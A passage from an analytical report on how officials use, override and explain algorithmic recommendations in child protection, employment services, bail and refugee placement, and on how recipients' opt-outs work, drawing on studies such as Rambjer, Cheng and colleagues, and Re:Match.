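The staff may not have noticed that the tool was broken. Someone who reads about five earlier reports and then sees a score of 6 may just trust the file more. This is still a good reason to let staff decide, because a rule that closed every low-scoring case would have closed some of these cases without anyone reading the file. The studies show that staff decisions moved towards the corrected score, but not that children were safer as a result, since even a correct score only estimates risk.

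### A smaller racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions that Allegheny staff made with those the tool would have made alone, using the corrected scores. They assumed that, on its own, the tool would have sent every case with a score of 15 or more for investigation:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
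|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff investigated about 2,400 fewer Black children and about 400 more white children than the tool alone would have (a child is counted once for each report). The county never planned to let the tool decide alone, and the size of the tool's gap between Black and white children depends on the assumed cutoff. A cutoff of 15 produces one of the largest gaps, but Cheng and colleagues found that staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cutoff they tried of 10 or higher.

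A smaller gap is an improvement if the tool was sending Black families for investigations they did not need, but it could be a loss if more of those children were in danger or if an investigation gave them access to useful services. In the study, the tool predicted its target outcomes better than staff did. But the missing-outcome problem also limits this comparison, because an investigation can itself change whether a child is removed or reported again, and the study had no random assignment to address this.

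Staff interviews suggest another reason not to treat the tool's greater accuracy as decisive. As in Colorado, staff were deciding whether the report in front of them called for an investigation, while the tool predicted what would happen over two years.

Officials do not always reduce racial disparities when they depart from recommendations. Albright, as summarised by Cheng and Chouldechova, found that Kentucky's judges overrode a recommendation against money bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than their tool, and Angelova and colleagues report that the judges who were more accurate than the tool also did better on fairness.

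Rambjer cites Grimon and Mills (2025) as a case in which officials and an algorithm together achieved better results in social services. For the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overriding them helps.

### Need and benefit

A tool's predictions being more accurate than officials' justifies letting it decide only if it predicts what the policy is trying to achieve. When programme places are allocated, a tool can predict correctly for every applicant and still select the wrong person if it predicts something other than the policy's goal.

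Suppose an employment service has one place on a language course and three jobseekers who could take it:

| Jobseeker | Chance of work without the course | Chance with the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Nurse trained abroad | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Electrician | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

A tool that predicts who will struggle most without help recommends the cleaner. On average, 1.35 of the three jobseekers would then find work. If a caseworker overrides the tool and picks the nurse, who would benefit most from help, the average rises to 1.55.

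Rambjer's first measure would nevertheless count this override as a mistake. If the cleaner takes the course, the nurse and the electrician are left to search alone, and their average chance of work is 60 per cent. If the nurse takes it, the average for the remaining two is 45 per cent. The caseworker therefore appears to have done 15 points worse than the tool, although her decision led to more employment. Without Rambjer's separate result on total employment, the 1.3-point gap could have been a sign of good judgement.

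The caseworker is not necessarily right to choose the nurse. Many people think that public services should help those who are worst off, even if the same money would achieve more elsewhere. Rambjer represents the choice with a weight between 0 and 1:

*value of a place = weight × chance of staying out of work without it + (1 − weight) × gain from it*

The weight ranges from 0, where only benefit counts, to 1, where only need counts. In the example, the cleaner should get the place if the weight is above 0.4, and the nurse should if it is below. Somebody has to choose the weight, because it cannot be derived from predictions.

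Rambjer proves that, if both aims count, ranking people by need is best at every budget only when the gain from a programme falls steadily as a person's unaided chances rise. The two aims would then not conflict, because the people who need help most would also gain most. Earlier studies generally find larger gains for people with poorer prospects, but they compare broad groups, such as those above and below the middle. A pattern that holds between two large groups can easily fail between two individuals, such as the cleaner and the nurse.

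Bail comes closer to meeting this condition. A defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside, so detaining the riskiest people prevents the most misconduct. Detention can still harm some defendants more than others, since only some have a job to lose. But the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the tool's target was close to the legal aim.

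The Swedish caseworkers could have improved on the tool by finding people like the nurse, but the fall in employment suggests that on average they did not, at least not within the first year. Some caseworkers may have been better at this than others. Among jobseekers sent to programmes, 32.8 per cent found full-time work within 12 months if their caseworker had done worse than the tool on the first measure, compared with 24.5 per cent if their caseworker had done better. This evidence is weak because there was no clear difference at six months.

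An agency that wants the greatest benefit could instead build a tool to predict how much each person would gain from the course. That is harder than predicting who will find work, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course, so it requires randomised trials or very detailed data.

### When should a recommendation bind?

The case for binding recommendations is strongest in bail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year in the city they studied, without any more people in jail. Automatic decisions would also treat similar defendants alike, whereas the judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent. A tool can beat most judges without being very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of six American bail tools in which the usual measure of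 accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Requiring every judge to follow the tool would also stop the judges who do better than the tool from overriding it. An agency might want to let only those judges override it, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. It could instead train judges to consider a defendant's finances and ignore race, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, or add the information that the better judges use to the tool. No one has yet properly tested either idea in their setting.

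Restricting the reasons for an override looks more practical than restricting who may make one. The Swedish agency could let caseworkers depart freely from a recommendation when they can document that a jobseeker has a job offer or is ineligible, and ask for a second opinion when they are relying on a general impression. This would keep the most clearly justified overrides but might lose some good ones, since caseworkers' judgements of who had good prospects were better than chance. A closed list of reasons would also have excluded overrides prompted by the Allegheny fault, because nobody would have thought to list the software losing a family's records.

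The case for making the tool's recommendations binding is weaker in Sweden and in child protection than in bail, because the outcome the tool targets is only part of what the policy is meant to achieve. The Swedish overrides did reduce early employment, so unlimited discretion has a drawback there too. But before making the recommendations compulsory, the agency would have to decide how much weight to give need relative to benefit, and check that the tool's ranking reflects that decision.

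A binding rule also makes the tool harder to check. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved only because some judges released people whom others would have kept in jail. If every judge had to follow the tool, everyone above the cutoff would be detained, and nobody could observe how many would have turned up in court. An employment service could avoid this problem by assigning a few places at random. A court could hardly release its highest-risk defendants by lottery, so it would have to rely on cases near the cutoff, which provide little evidence about people with the highest scores.

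## Do explanations and display choices keep the decision open?

An override is most useful when the official has information that the tool lacks, such as a jobseeker's job offer or a family's record being longer than the score reflects. But first she has to notice that the recommendation might be wrong. Agencies can try to help her notice by explaining recommendations or changing what she sees on screen.

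### Three uses of an explanation

Suppose the Swedish tool recommends Independent Search for a nurse, and the screen shows that her ten years of experience and the low unemployment in her area raised her score. The caseworker may know that she left nursing long ago and realize that the record is out of date. If the nurse gets the same explanation, she can point out the mistake herself. But they may both find the reasons sensible and accept the recommendation without checking it.

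An explanation can therefore help an official spot an error, help a recipient contest the result, or persuade either of them to accept it. The adherence rate cannot show whether an explanation has helped officials or just persuaded them. Take 100 cases with two options each, in which the tool recommends the right option 80 times:

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Adherence rate | Correct decisions |
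|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 80 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% | 80 |
| Explanation that reveals errors | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92 |

The persuasive explanation raises adherence by 12 percentage points without improving decisions, because officials accept six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones. The explanation that reveals errors leads to 12 more correct decisions, but adherence doesn't change.

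### Do explanations help officials spot errors?

Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether explanations help people spot an algorithm's mistakes. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) cites research in which explanations did help (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) and research in which they persuaded people to follow incorrect advice (van der Waa and colleagues, 2021). Buçinca and colleagues found that people do not think hard about explanations, and that explanations worked better when combined with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people stop and think before they accept advice.

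The type of explanation may also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, describes earlier work in which causal explanations helped participants notice when an AI system was wrong. But when the system was right and its explanation was flawed, most participants tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the result.

Two experiments come closer to public services because they involved police officers. Selten and colleagues gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock tool recommended one of them. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation fitted or contradicted officers' usual professional judgement, and whether it came with a reason. After the robbery, for example, the tool might recommend a place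 near the motorway because robbers often escape that way.

The explanations had no statistically significant effect on how much officers trusted the recommendations, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Officers trusted a recommendation more when it fitted their professional judgement, and they were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted. The experiment could not show whether the explanations helped officers spot errors, because it did not define either location as wrong.

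Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, built errors into the task. In each of eight rounds, 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people read investigation notes, chose where to send a patrol, saw a mock tool's recommendation and then made a final choice. Participants received no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both. The explanations included the tool's confidence, the factors behind the prediction and a similar past case.

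No type of explanation made either group better at following the tool when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. On average, the former officers chose correctly in about four rounds and the lay participants in about three. The researchers had decided in advance which answers were correct, so these scores can be compared with those of simple strategies. Always following the tool would have given four correct answers, and always following the notes five. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could have got seven.

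The explanations did affect participants' opinions. Former officers who got text and visuals together reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. With only about three officers per type of explanation, this difference could easily be due to chance. The lay participants rated visual explanations, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation, but they did not make better decisions with them. An agency that asked its staff whether they liked the explanations could therefore get a misleadingly positive answer. Twelve lay participants said they accepted the tool's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking it was too much work.

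These were short exercises with invented tools, so they don't show that explanations can never help. A list of the facts the tool used might work better than an argument for its conclusion, because an official can compare those facts with what she knows. In Allegheny County, a line reading "previous reports: 0" next to a file containing five reports might have exposed the fault in the child-protection tool. In Colorado, a list of inputs could have shown caseworkers that criminal records did not affect the score. The ranked list of influential features that Swedish caseworkers now get would allow this comparison only if it also showed the recorded values.

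An accurate list of inputs may show that the tool didn't use information about job offers, but the caseworker still has to ask whether this jobseeker has one.

### Can recipients use an explanation?

Experiments with members of the public have tested whether explanations increase trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* found in two experiments that they do. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* tested how transparency affects the perceived trustworthiness of decisions about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud.

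Trust measures persuasion, so it does not show whether people could find a mistake or get a decision changed. Someone who learns from an explanation exactly why an agency got her case wrong may trust the agency less, even though the explanation helped her.

Telling people what they can do next seems more useful. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), a conference abstract, describes an experiment with 1,005 participants in which some explanations also gave people an alternative way to act. This had a "limited but real" effect on trust, although the main value of such advice may be practical. For example, an employment service could tell a jobseeker that her record shows no experience as a nurse, and that a caseworker can correct this and run the tool again. She couldn't work out what to check or how to get it changed if the service told her only that the tool considered her work history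 and her local labour market.

An agency could test how well explanations keep a decision open by sending different versions to people whose records contain a known error and counting how many people get the error corrected with each version. The agency would have to correct the remaining errors afterwards. The test would be useful whether or not the law entitles recipients to an explanation.

Matching tools are harder to explain to recipients. In the earlier example with three families and three towns, family A went to town Y because family B would have lost more if it hadn't gone to town X. Family A can check its own details, but it can't check B's predicted chance of work without seeing private information. So an honest explanation would tell family A why it didn't get X, but wouldn't give it everything it needs to challenge the result.

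### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested display choices in real decisions on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, based on how likely the university would have been to admit a similar applicant in the past. The score was meant to help them decide where to direct their attention. It came with no recommendation, and no applicant advanced or was eliminated because of the score alone.

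The researchers built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, one trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate on early applicants from the year of the experiment, at 0.81 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

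For each applicant, a computer picked one of the two scores at random and displayed it. Officers did not know which model it came from. Because neither model was clearly better, the researchers could vary the scores without knowingly giving anyone a worse prediction.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those whose higher score appeared on the screen and 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score did. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It did not grow consistently as the two scores got further apart, and applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model showed no sign of an effect.

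Lee and colleagues say the results rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. With an admission rate of about 4 per cent, one point would be a relative increase of about a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of model did not largely determine who got in, but it does not rule out a modest effect on an applicant's chances.

The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored small differences. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also had no group without scores, so it does not show whether having a score at all changed decisions. The officers did not see that the models disagreed, so the results don't show how they would respond to a warning that a prediction was uncertain.

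These scores mostly left the decision open under the first part of the test for a de facto allocation, because a different score would seldom have changed the outcome. The officers were experienced and had essays, recommendation letters and other material to consider. A caseworker with less information about a person might respond more strongly to the same kind of score.

### A score or only a category

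Sweden's 2022 tool showed caseworkers a category but not the score. The cutoff for newly registered jobseekers was 0.2, so the tool recommended Intensive Support for someone with a score of 0.19 and Independent Search for someone with 0.21. The caseworker could not see that both scores were close to the cutoff.

On the caseworker's screen, a jobseeker with a score of 0.21 looked the same as one with a score of 0.90. The average score in Rambjer's sample was 0.50, so the jobseeker with 0.21 was well below what was typical for people recommended Independent Search. If the caseworker had known this, she might have spent longer asking about the jobseeker's prospects or looked more closely at a course.

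She could have got a hint by correcting the jobseeker's details and running the tool again. If a small correction changed the category, the case was probably close to the cutoff. But she would have learned nothing this way if all the details were already right.

Showing the score would have had drawbacks too. A caseworker could easily misread 0.21 as a 21 per cent chance of finding work. Once the cutoff began to vary with time out of work, she would also have needed to know which cutoff currently applied to the jobseeker. Officials who can see the score and the cutoff may adjust their answers to move someone across it, as some Polish caseworkers did even without seeing a score.

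A number without a recommended action can also make decisions less consistent, because teams may respond differently to a middling score, such as the 12 that frustrated caseworkers in Colorado. Showing the category with a note such as "close to the cutoff" would help officials see which cases need a closer look without implying that the score is very precise. The agency would still have to decide what counts as close, and caseworkers might stop noticing the note if it appeared too often.

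There is some field evidence that officials can use a numerical score well. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment in which some child-protection workers could see a risk score. Among children who scored 20 and whose cases staff closed without an investigation, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when staff could not see the score and 0.1 above when they could. Staff who saw the score therefore seem to have been better at choosing which high-scoring cases to close.

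The study also estimated what would have happened if staff had investigated slightly more of the high-scoring children, and found no significant benefit. In that setting, making the score more binding would probably not have helped much. But the experiment compared a score with no score, so it cannot show whether a category would have worked as well as a score.

### One option or a ranked list

A single recommendation is quick to use, but the official has to think of the alternatives herself. Swiss placement officers saw only one recommended canton, whereas Dutch staff can compare three suggested regions and add others.

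With a matching tool, the order of the list depends on what the agency wants officials to consider. For family A in the earlier example, an agency could show either of these figures:

| Town | Family A's chance of work | Value after the expected loss to later families |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.30 |
| Y | 50% | 0.45 |
| Z | 30% | 0.30 |

A list ordered by family A's own chances puts X first, and one ordered by the overall value puts Y first. An official who sees only the family's own chances will want to choose X. That would help family A, but later families would lose more than A gains. If she sees only the overall value, she may not realise that the family is giving up its best option. Showing both figures makes the conflict clear, although two figures take longer to explain and use.

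A list can also make a decision look more open than it is. If all three suggested places are far from the family's relatives, the official can choose among them, but none meets the family's need. Allowing her to add a place solves this only if the final decision-maker takes her addition seriously.

Comparing Switzerland with the Netherlands cannot show how much a list changes officials' decisions, because the two countries differ in much more than the display. The Medicare trial cannot show it either, because its participants were choosing for themselves and both lists used the same order. An agency could test this by randomly giving placement officers either one suggestion or three, while calculating the ranking the same way in every case.

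### A recommendation only in some cases

An agency can also withhold a recommendation when the prediction is uncertain, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest. In Sweden, the tool could have withheld its recommendation for new jobseekers with scores between 0.15 and 0.25. The people who scored 0.19 and 0.21 would then have gone to a caseworker without opposite labels.

This creates two new cutoffs. A jobseeker with a score of 0.14 would still get a recommendation of Intensive Support, while one with a score of 0.16 would get none. This difference matters less than getting opposite recommendations, but nearly identical people would still be treated differently.

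It also takes caseworkers more than eight extra hours per 1,000 jobseekers if 50 of them fall in the gap and each needs another ten minutes. The outcome would depend more on which caseworker a jobseeker met. Accuracy could also fall, since Swedish caseworkers were on average worse than the tool at selecting people who would find full-time work without help. The loss might be small near the cutoff, where the choice is close, but Rambjer's average does not show how caseworkers did there.

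Withholding some recommendations may change how officials respond to the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models several possibilities. In one, judges respond more strongly when they see recommendations often, so showing fewer would make each one less influential. In others, judges respond less as they see more warnings or more errors. Removing the least certain recommendations could then make officials follow the rest more closely. These are theoretical models, so an agency would have to measure how its own officials respond.

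Even a blank screen gives officials information about a jobseeker if they know that it appears only in borderline cases. That may be a good thing, because it directs their attention to the cases where their own judgement is most likely to matter.

### Asking for the official's judgement first

Finally, the software could have the official enter her own decision before it shows the recommendation. She would then have to think about the case without knowing the tool's answer. If her decision differed from the recommendation, she could look for the reason.

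Recording both decisions would also help an agency estimate its influence rate. If an official's first decision differs from the recommendation in 30 cases, and she changes six of those after seeing it, the influence rate is 20 per cent. But people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just recorded, so the rate could be higher in an office that shows the recommendation from the start.

That reluctance is also the main drawback. The Dutch officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment were already inclined to trust recommendations that fitted their professional judgement. If officials mostly use a tool to confirm what they have decided, it will rarely correct their mistakes. This may be partly why scores rarely changed decisions in Colorado, where teams were supposed to assess each case first, but it could also be because the scores didn't come with a recommended action.

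All participants in Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment chose before seeing the recommendation. Without a comparison group, the experiment does not show whether asking people to choose first helps. But the participants' poor results suggest that asking for a first decision is not enough to make people good at judging when to change it.

The extra step would take up little of a child-protection meeting where a team already discusses each report for several minutes, but more of a Kentucky judge's short phone call. In a court where most judges select defendants less accurately than the tool, the step might also lead them to keep decisions that the tool would have improved.

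## What does an opt-out need in order to work?

Recipients can sometimes stop a recommendation from settling their case by refusing it or the tool that produced it. An opt-out is a right to refuse in this way and have the case handled differently. Its value depends mostly on how much refusing disadvantages the recipient and what she gets instead.

### The parts of an opt-out

Suppose an employment service tells jobseekers that they may opt out of profiling. This could mean that a jobseeker can stop the software from using some of her data, such as her earlier spells of unemployment. It could also mean that the software won't calculate a score for her at all, or only that she can turn down a course after the software recommends it.

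The rights to withhold records, refuse a score and refuse a recommended course protect a jobseeker from different things. If she withholds her records but still gets a score, the software has to put something in their place, and it may treat an unknown work history as no work history. If she refuses the score, a caseworker may still send her on the same course. If she refuses only the course, the score stays on file and can influence the next offer.

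A person who has to decide at registration whether to opt out doesn't yet know what the tool would recommend, so she may give up a place she would have wanted. If she can wait for the recommendation, she knows what she is refusing, but the caseworker has also seen it and may find it hard to disregard. For families, the agency must also decide who can refuse, because one parent may like a town that the other wants to turn down.

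The cost and the alternative can make the same right useful in one office and useless in another:

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| What the jobseeker refuses | The score | The score |
| When she can refuse | At registration | At registration |
| Cost of refusing | None | Benefits start six weeks later |
| What she gets instead | A meeting within a week with a caseworker who can offer any programme | Independent Search |

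Profiling is formally optional at both offices, but a jobseeker at the South office who needs a course can avoid the score only by giving up six weeks of income and the course itself. In Sweden, jobseekers who refuse a programme similarly risk a sanction. A right to human review can also be useless if the reviewer lacks the authority or time to reach a different result.

### Few people leave a default

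Many people will not use an opt-out even when it is easy and the alternatives are good. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied people over 65 in Medicare Part D who also qualified for Medicaid, the American public health cover for people on low incomes. If someone in this group doesn't choose a drug plan when they turn 65, the government enrols them in one drawn at random from those that are free to them. A letter tells them which plan it is, and they can pick another before their cover starts or switch in any later month.

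The free plans differ mainly in the drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

Only 16 per cent of new members chose a different plan before their cover began, and after five years only 45 per cent had ever made a choice. Some of the others may have been happy with the plan the government randomly assigned them. But most members could choose from at least five free plans, and a random draw from five would give someone her favourite only about a fifth of the time. Luck could therefore explain roughly 20 of the 84 per cent who initially kept their assigned plan.

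The default changes when a plan's price rises above the government's subsidy. On 1 January, the government moves the members it had placed in that plan to another free plan, chosen at random, unless they object. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared members of plans priced just below the subsidy with members of plans priced just above it. Fewer than 1 per cent of the first group changed plans, but about 97 per cent of the second did, nearly all because they let the government move them.

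Members whose default changed spent 6.4 per cent less on drugs than they otherwise would have. The fall was 12.6 per cent for people moved to one of the plans that covered fewest of their existing drugs, and 4.3 per cent for the rest. Lower spending doesn't always harm patients, but spending on valuable drugs for chronic illness fell markedly. Even so, people given the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose their own plan than people given the best-fitting ones.

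An agency therefore can't rely on people to leave a default that harms them. The exact rates may not carry over to jobseekers or refugees, and the default here was assigned at random rather than recommended by a tool. But most people didn't opt out, even though they had notice, time and decent alternatives and could do so at little cost. Even under such conditions, a low refusal rate is poor evidence that recipients are content. It also doesn't show that the right to refuse is meaningless. To judge that, an agency would also need to know how long people who refused had to wait and how many got a different result.

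Improving the default may help more people than improving the opt-out. Maine uses members' past prescriptions to assign them to plans that cover their drugs. Most people will probably stay in the assigned plan there too, but it is more likely to suit them.

### Turning down a city

In 2023 a programme called Re:Match offered displaced Ukrainians in Poland a move to a German town or city. Each household said how much it cared about 16 features of a place, such as job training or a Ukrainian community. An algorithm used these answers to propose a match, and the household had up to a week to accept or reject it.

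Smith, Celeste and colleagues (2024), in *Re:Match*, report that 42 per cent of those offered a match withdrew. Most of these households said they withdrew because of an unrelated emergency, such as a medical problem, and the researchers found no link between withdrawal and the quality of the match or the size of the city. Larger households withdrew more often, with a rate of 60 per cent among those with four or more members, compared with 38 per cent among single people.

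These refugees could refuse without great hardship because they were already in a safe country, and some had homes and jobs there. Smith and colleagues expect that people in camps or reception centres would withdraw much less often.

The programme moved 78 people to six municipalities in its first year. About a month after arriving, 43 adults answered a survey, and 74 per cent of them said the move had been a good decision for them and their family. The survey did not cover people who had turned down their match, so it probably makes the offers look better than they were. Some of the researchers also work for Pairity, the organisation that made the algorithm. A second phase moved 59 more people in 2024, and according to Global Compact on Refugees' *Re:Match*, 94 per cent of participants would recommend the programme.

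People did not always get what they asked for. Among those who gave high priority to jobs in their field, 91 per cent went to a city that had such jobs. The figure was 50 per cent for quick access to private housing and 25 per cent for living near friends or family. The last figure contradicts the evaluation's summary, which says the programme met every priority at least half the time.

Staff also influenced what people asked for. Many participants wanted a large city because they assumed that small German towns lacked services. Interviewers began explaining that trains connected these towns to larger cities, and that housing was often easier to find in the small towns. The information was useful, but the programme also had an interest in changing people's minds, because it was short of places in large cities.

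Germany's Match'In project takes asylum seekers' preferences into account but apparently doesn't let them refuse a placement. German states usually distribute asylum seekers among municipalities by quota. Match'In (2026) describes how two universities and four states developed an algorithm that ranks municipalities for each person, based on needs such as health care and preferences such as hobbies or living close to nature. The authority receives the ranking as a proposal, and the project's description mentions no right to refuse the place. The project is now adapting the algorithm for families and building an app for asylum seekers to enter their own details.

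FAU's *“Match’In” Pilot Project* (2025) reports that the project's researchers concluded its placements fit people better than a mostly random allocation. That is plausible, since the algorithm was built to take people's needs and wishes into account.

In the United States, a matching system for Ukrainian refugees called RUTH also uses their own preferences about where to live, together with the priorities of the American sponsors they need to enter the country. Killea, Teytelboym and Trapp (2023) deployed it with the resettlement agency HIAS.

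### Why one refusal affects other people

A Medicare member can leave her drug plan without pushing anyone else out of theirs, but refusals are harder to accommodate when a tool matches people to limited places. In the earlier example with three families and three towns, the best arrangement puts family A in town Y, B in X and C in Z, and the families' chances of finding work add up to 1.35.

Suppose A refuses Y and leaves the programme. Family C can then move from Z to Y, which raises its chance of finding work from 30 to 35 per cent. But if A refuses the day before everyone travels, C may already have a school place and a flat in Z, and Y stays empty. If A instead stays in the programme and insists on X, its opt-out forces B to move.

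Re:Match offered homes that people had refused to others on its waiting list. For its last group, it matched households to all the available homes on 11 August 2023, waited to see who accepted, and then interviewed more people from the list. On 22 August it matched them to the homes that were left. Six households, or 12 people, moved as a result of this second round, and nobody who had already accepted a home had to give it up.

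For an opt-out to work, an agency without a waiting list would need spare places or families willing to swap. Keeping flats empty in case someone refuses makes other families who need them wait, so the agency has to weigh that wait against the freedom to refuse.

### Choosing above a floor

Agencies can also let families choose within limits. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose a method that follows people's preferences as long as the average predicted outcome stays above a floor. It works as follows:

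1. The agency sets the floor and puts the families in a random order.
2. The first family gets its favourite place if there is still a way to place everyone else that meets the floor. Otherwise, the method tries the family's next choice.
3. The other families choose in turn from the places that are left, under the same condition.
4. Families that can't get any place on their list, or have no preferences, wait until the end. The tool then places them wherever the predicted results are best.

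Suppose family A goes first and wants town X. With A in X, the best possible total is 1.20. If the agency requires a total of at least 1.20, an average of 0.40 per family, A gets X. If it requires at least 1.30, only the original arrangement qualifies, and A goes to Y regardless of its preference.

The choices open to each family if it goes first are:

| Floor on the total | Family A | Family B | Family C |
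|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | Y | X | Z |
| 1.20 | X, Y or Z | X, Y or Z | Y or Z |
| 1.15 | X, Y or Z | X, Y or Z | X, Y or Z |

With a floor of 1.20, family C can't have X even if it goes first, because the best total with C in X is 1.15. The order in which families choose also matters, because A can't have X if B goes first and picks it.

Acharya and colleagues suggest letting the families whose prospects vary least between places choose first, because their choices pose the least risk to the floor. In the example, family C would go first. In a test on refugee data, this order gave more families one of their top three places than a typical random order did. But the researchers acknowledge that it could push people from particular backgrounds towards the back of the queue.

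A family can't do better under this method by lying about its preferences, because its answers are used only to choose among the places already open to it. This guarantee may fail if families say they have no preference only because they know too little about the places.

The floor protects the average but not each family. If A takes X, B's chance of work falls from 55 per cent to at most 30, even though the total still meets the floor of 1.20. An agency that considers this loss too large would need a separate limit on how much each family can lose.

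Acharya and colleagues simulated their method for 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in 2016. Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred it from which places similar refugees had later left:

| | Predicted employment | Families in one of their top three places |
|---|---|---|
| Floor low enough not to restrict choices | 41% | 25% |
| Highest possible floor | Just under 52% | 15% |

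Most of the predicted gain in employment, from the families' actual rate of 34 per cent to 41 per cent, came from the tool's placements rather than the families' choices. The researchers had cut each family's list to its top ten places, and the tool placed any family that couldn't get one of them. When they used complete lists, predicted employment was only 36 per cent. These gains are also projections, and GeoMatch's measured effect in Switzerland was much smaller than its backtest had suggested.

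Even when the floor imposed no restriction, only a quarter of families got one of their top three places, because many seemed to want the same ones. The method also gives no one a right to refuse a placement. A refugee in the United States can move away from her assigned place, but Acharya and colleagues note that she may lose her reception benefits if she leaves before they end, normally 90 days after arrival.

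### A limited number of overrides

An agency could also let officials make a limited number of exceptions for recipients, for example ten a month. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how an official would use such an allowance in homelessness services. In each period, two households need the same place. The default gives it to the household in greater need, but the official can use an exception to give it to the other household if that one would benefit more.

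Suppose the official has one override and two periods left. Half the time the default is already the best choice, a quarter of the time an override would add a benefit of 2, and a quarter of the time it would add 10. The value of saving the override for the last period is:

*0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3*

She should therefore override now for a benefit of 10 but not for a benefit of 2. A household that would gain 2 from an override misses out in the first period, while an identical household would get the place in the second, when she no longer has a reason to save the override. If the default is right in the second period, the override expires unused.

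An allowance of overrides gives officials explicit permission to disagree with the tool, which might make them less afraid of blame. But they have to ration their overrides, and once they run out, the tool's recommendation decides every remaining case until the allowance renews. A recipient's chance of an exception therefore depends partly on when they arrive and how many overrides the official has left.

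Pokharel and colleagues also prove that doubling the value of every override would not change how often an official with good judgment uses one, because the value of waiting would double too. How much the benefit varies between households matters more. The official should save her overrides if a few households would gain far more than the rest, but can use them earlier if most would gain about the same.

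The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgement rather than a scoring tool, so the researchers reconstructed a typical rule from the records and counted departures from it. When the rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send households to an emergency shelter instead if more people had recently left transitional housing. They also departed from the rule more often on Mondays than later in the week.

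This fits the idea that officials ration their discretion, but caseworkers may just have filled beds as they became free. The researchers point out that staffing could also explain the Monday pattern. The records therefore do not show what would happen if an agency introduced a fixed allowance.

If an agency did try limiting the number of overrides per official, it should not count corrections of factual errors, such as a missing job offer, toward the limit. It should also count recipients' refusals separately, because an official who lost an override with each refusal would have a reason to talk recipients out of refusing.

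An allowance limits the number of exceptions but not how much each one lowers the total. In the three-family example, moving A to X lowers the total by 0.15, and moving C there lowers it by 0.20. An allowance of one override would permit either move, whereas a floor of 1.20 would permit only moving A. But an allowance is easier to explain, and an agency can use it without a matching tool.

### Do opt-outs favour the informed?

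One objection to opt-outs is that they mostly help confident, well-informed people and make the overall allocation worse for everyone else. Some evidence supports both parts of this objection. The people who signed up for the Medicare advice trial were younger and better off than those who did not. In the American refugee simulation, following families' complete preference lists would have cut predicted employment from almost 52 per cent to 36 per cent. If losses are that large, an unlimited right to choose could defeat the purpose of a matching tool.

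However, the Medicare default study suggests that the people who make active choices are not a fixed group. Some members faced a new default several times as plans left the market, and 26.5 per cent of them chose for themselves on some occasions but not on others. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between people explain about a third of the variation in attention, and passing circumstances explain the rest. A third is still a substantial share, and someone who misses a deadline is no better off because she might have met it in another year.

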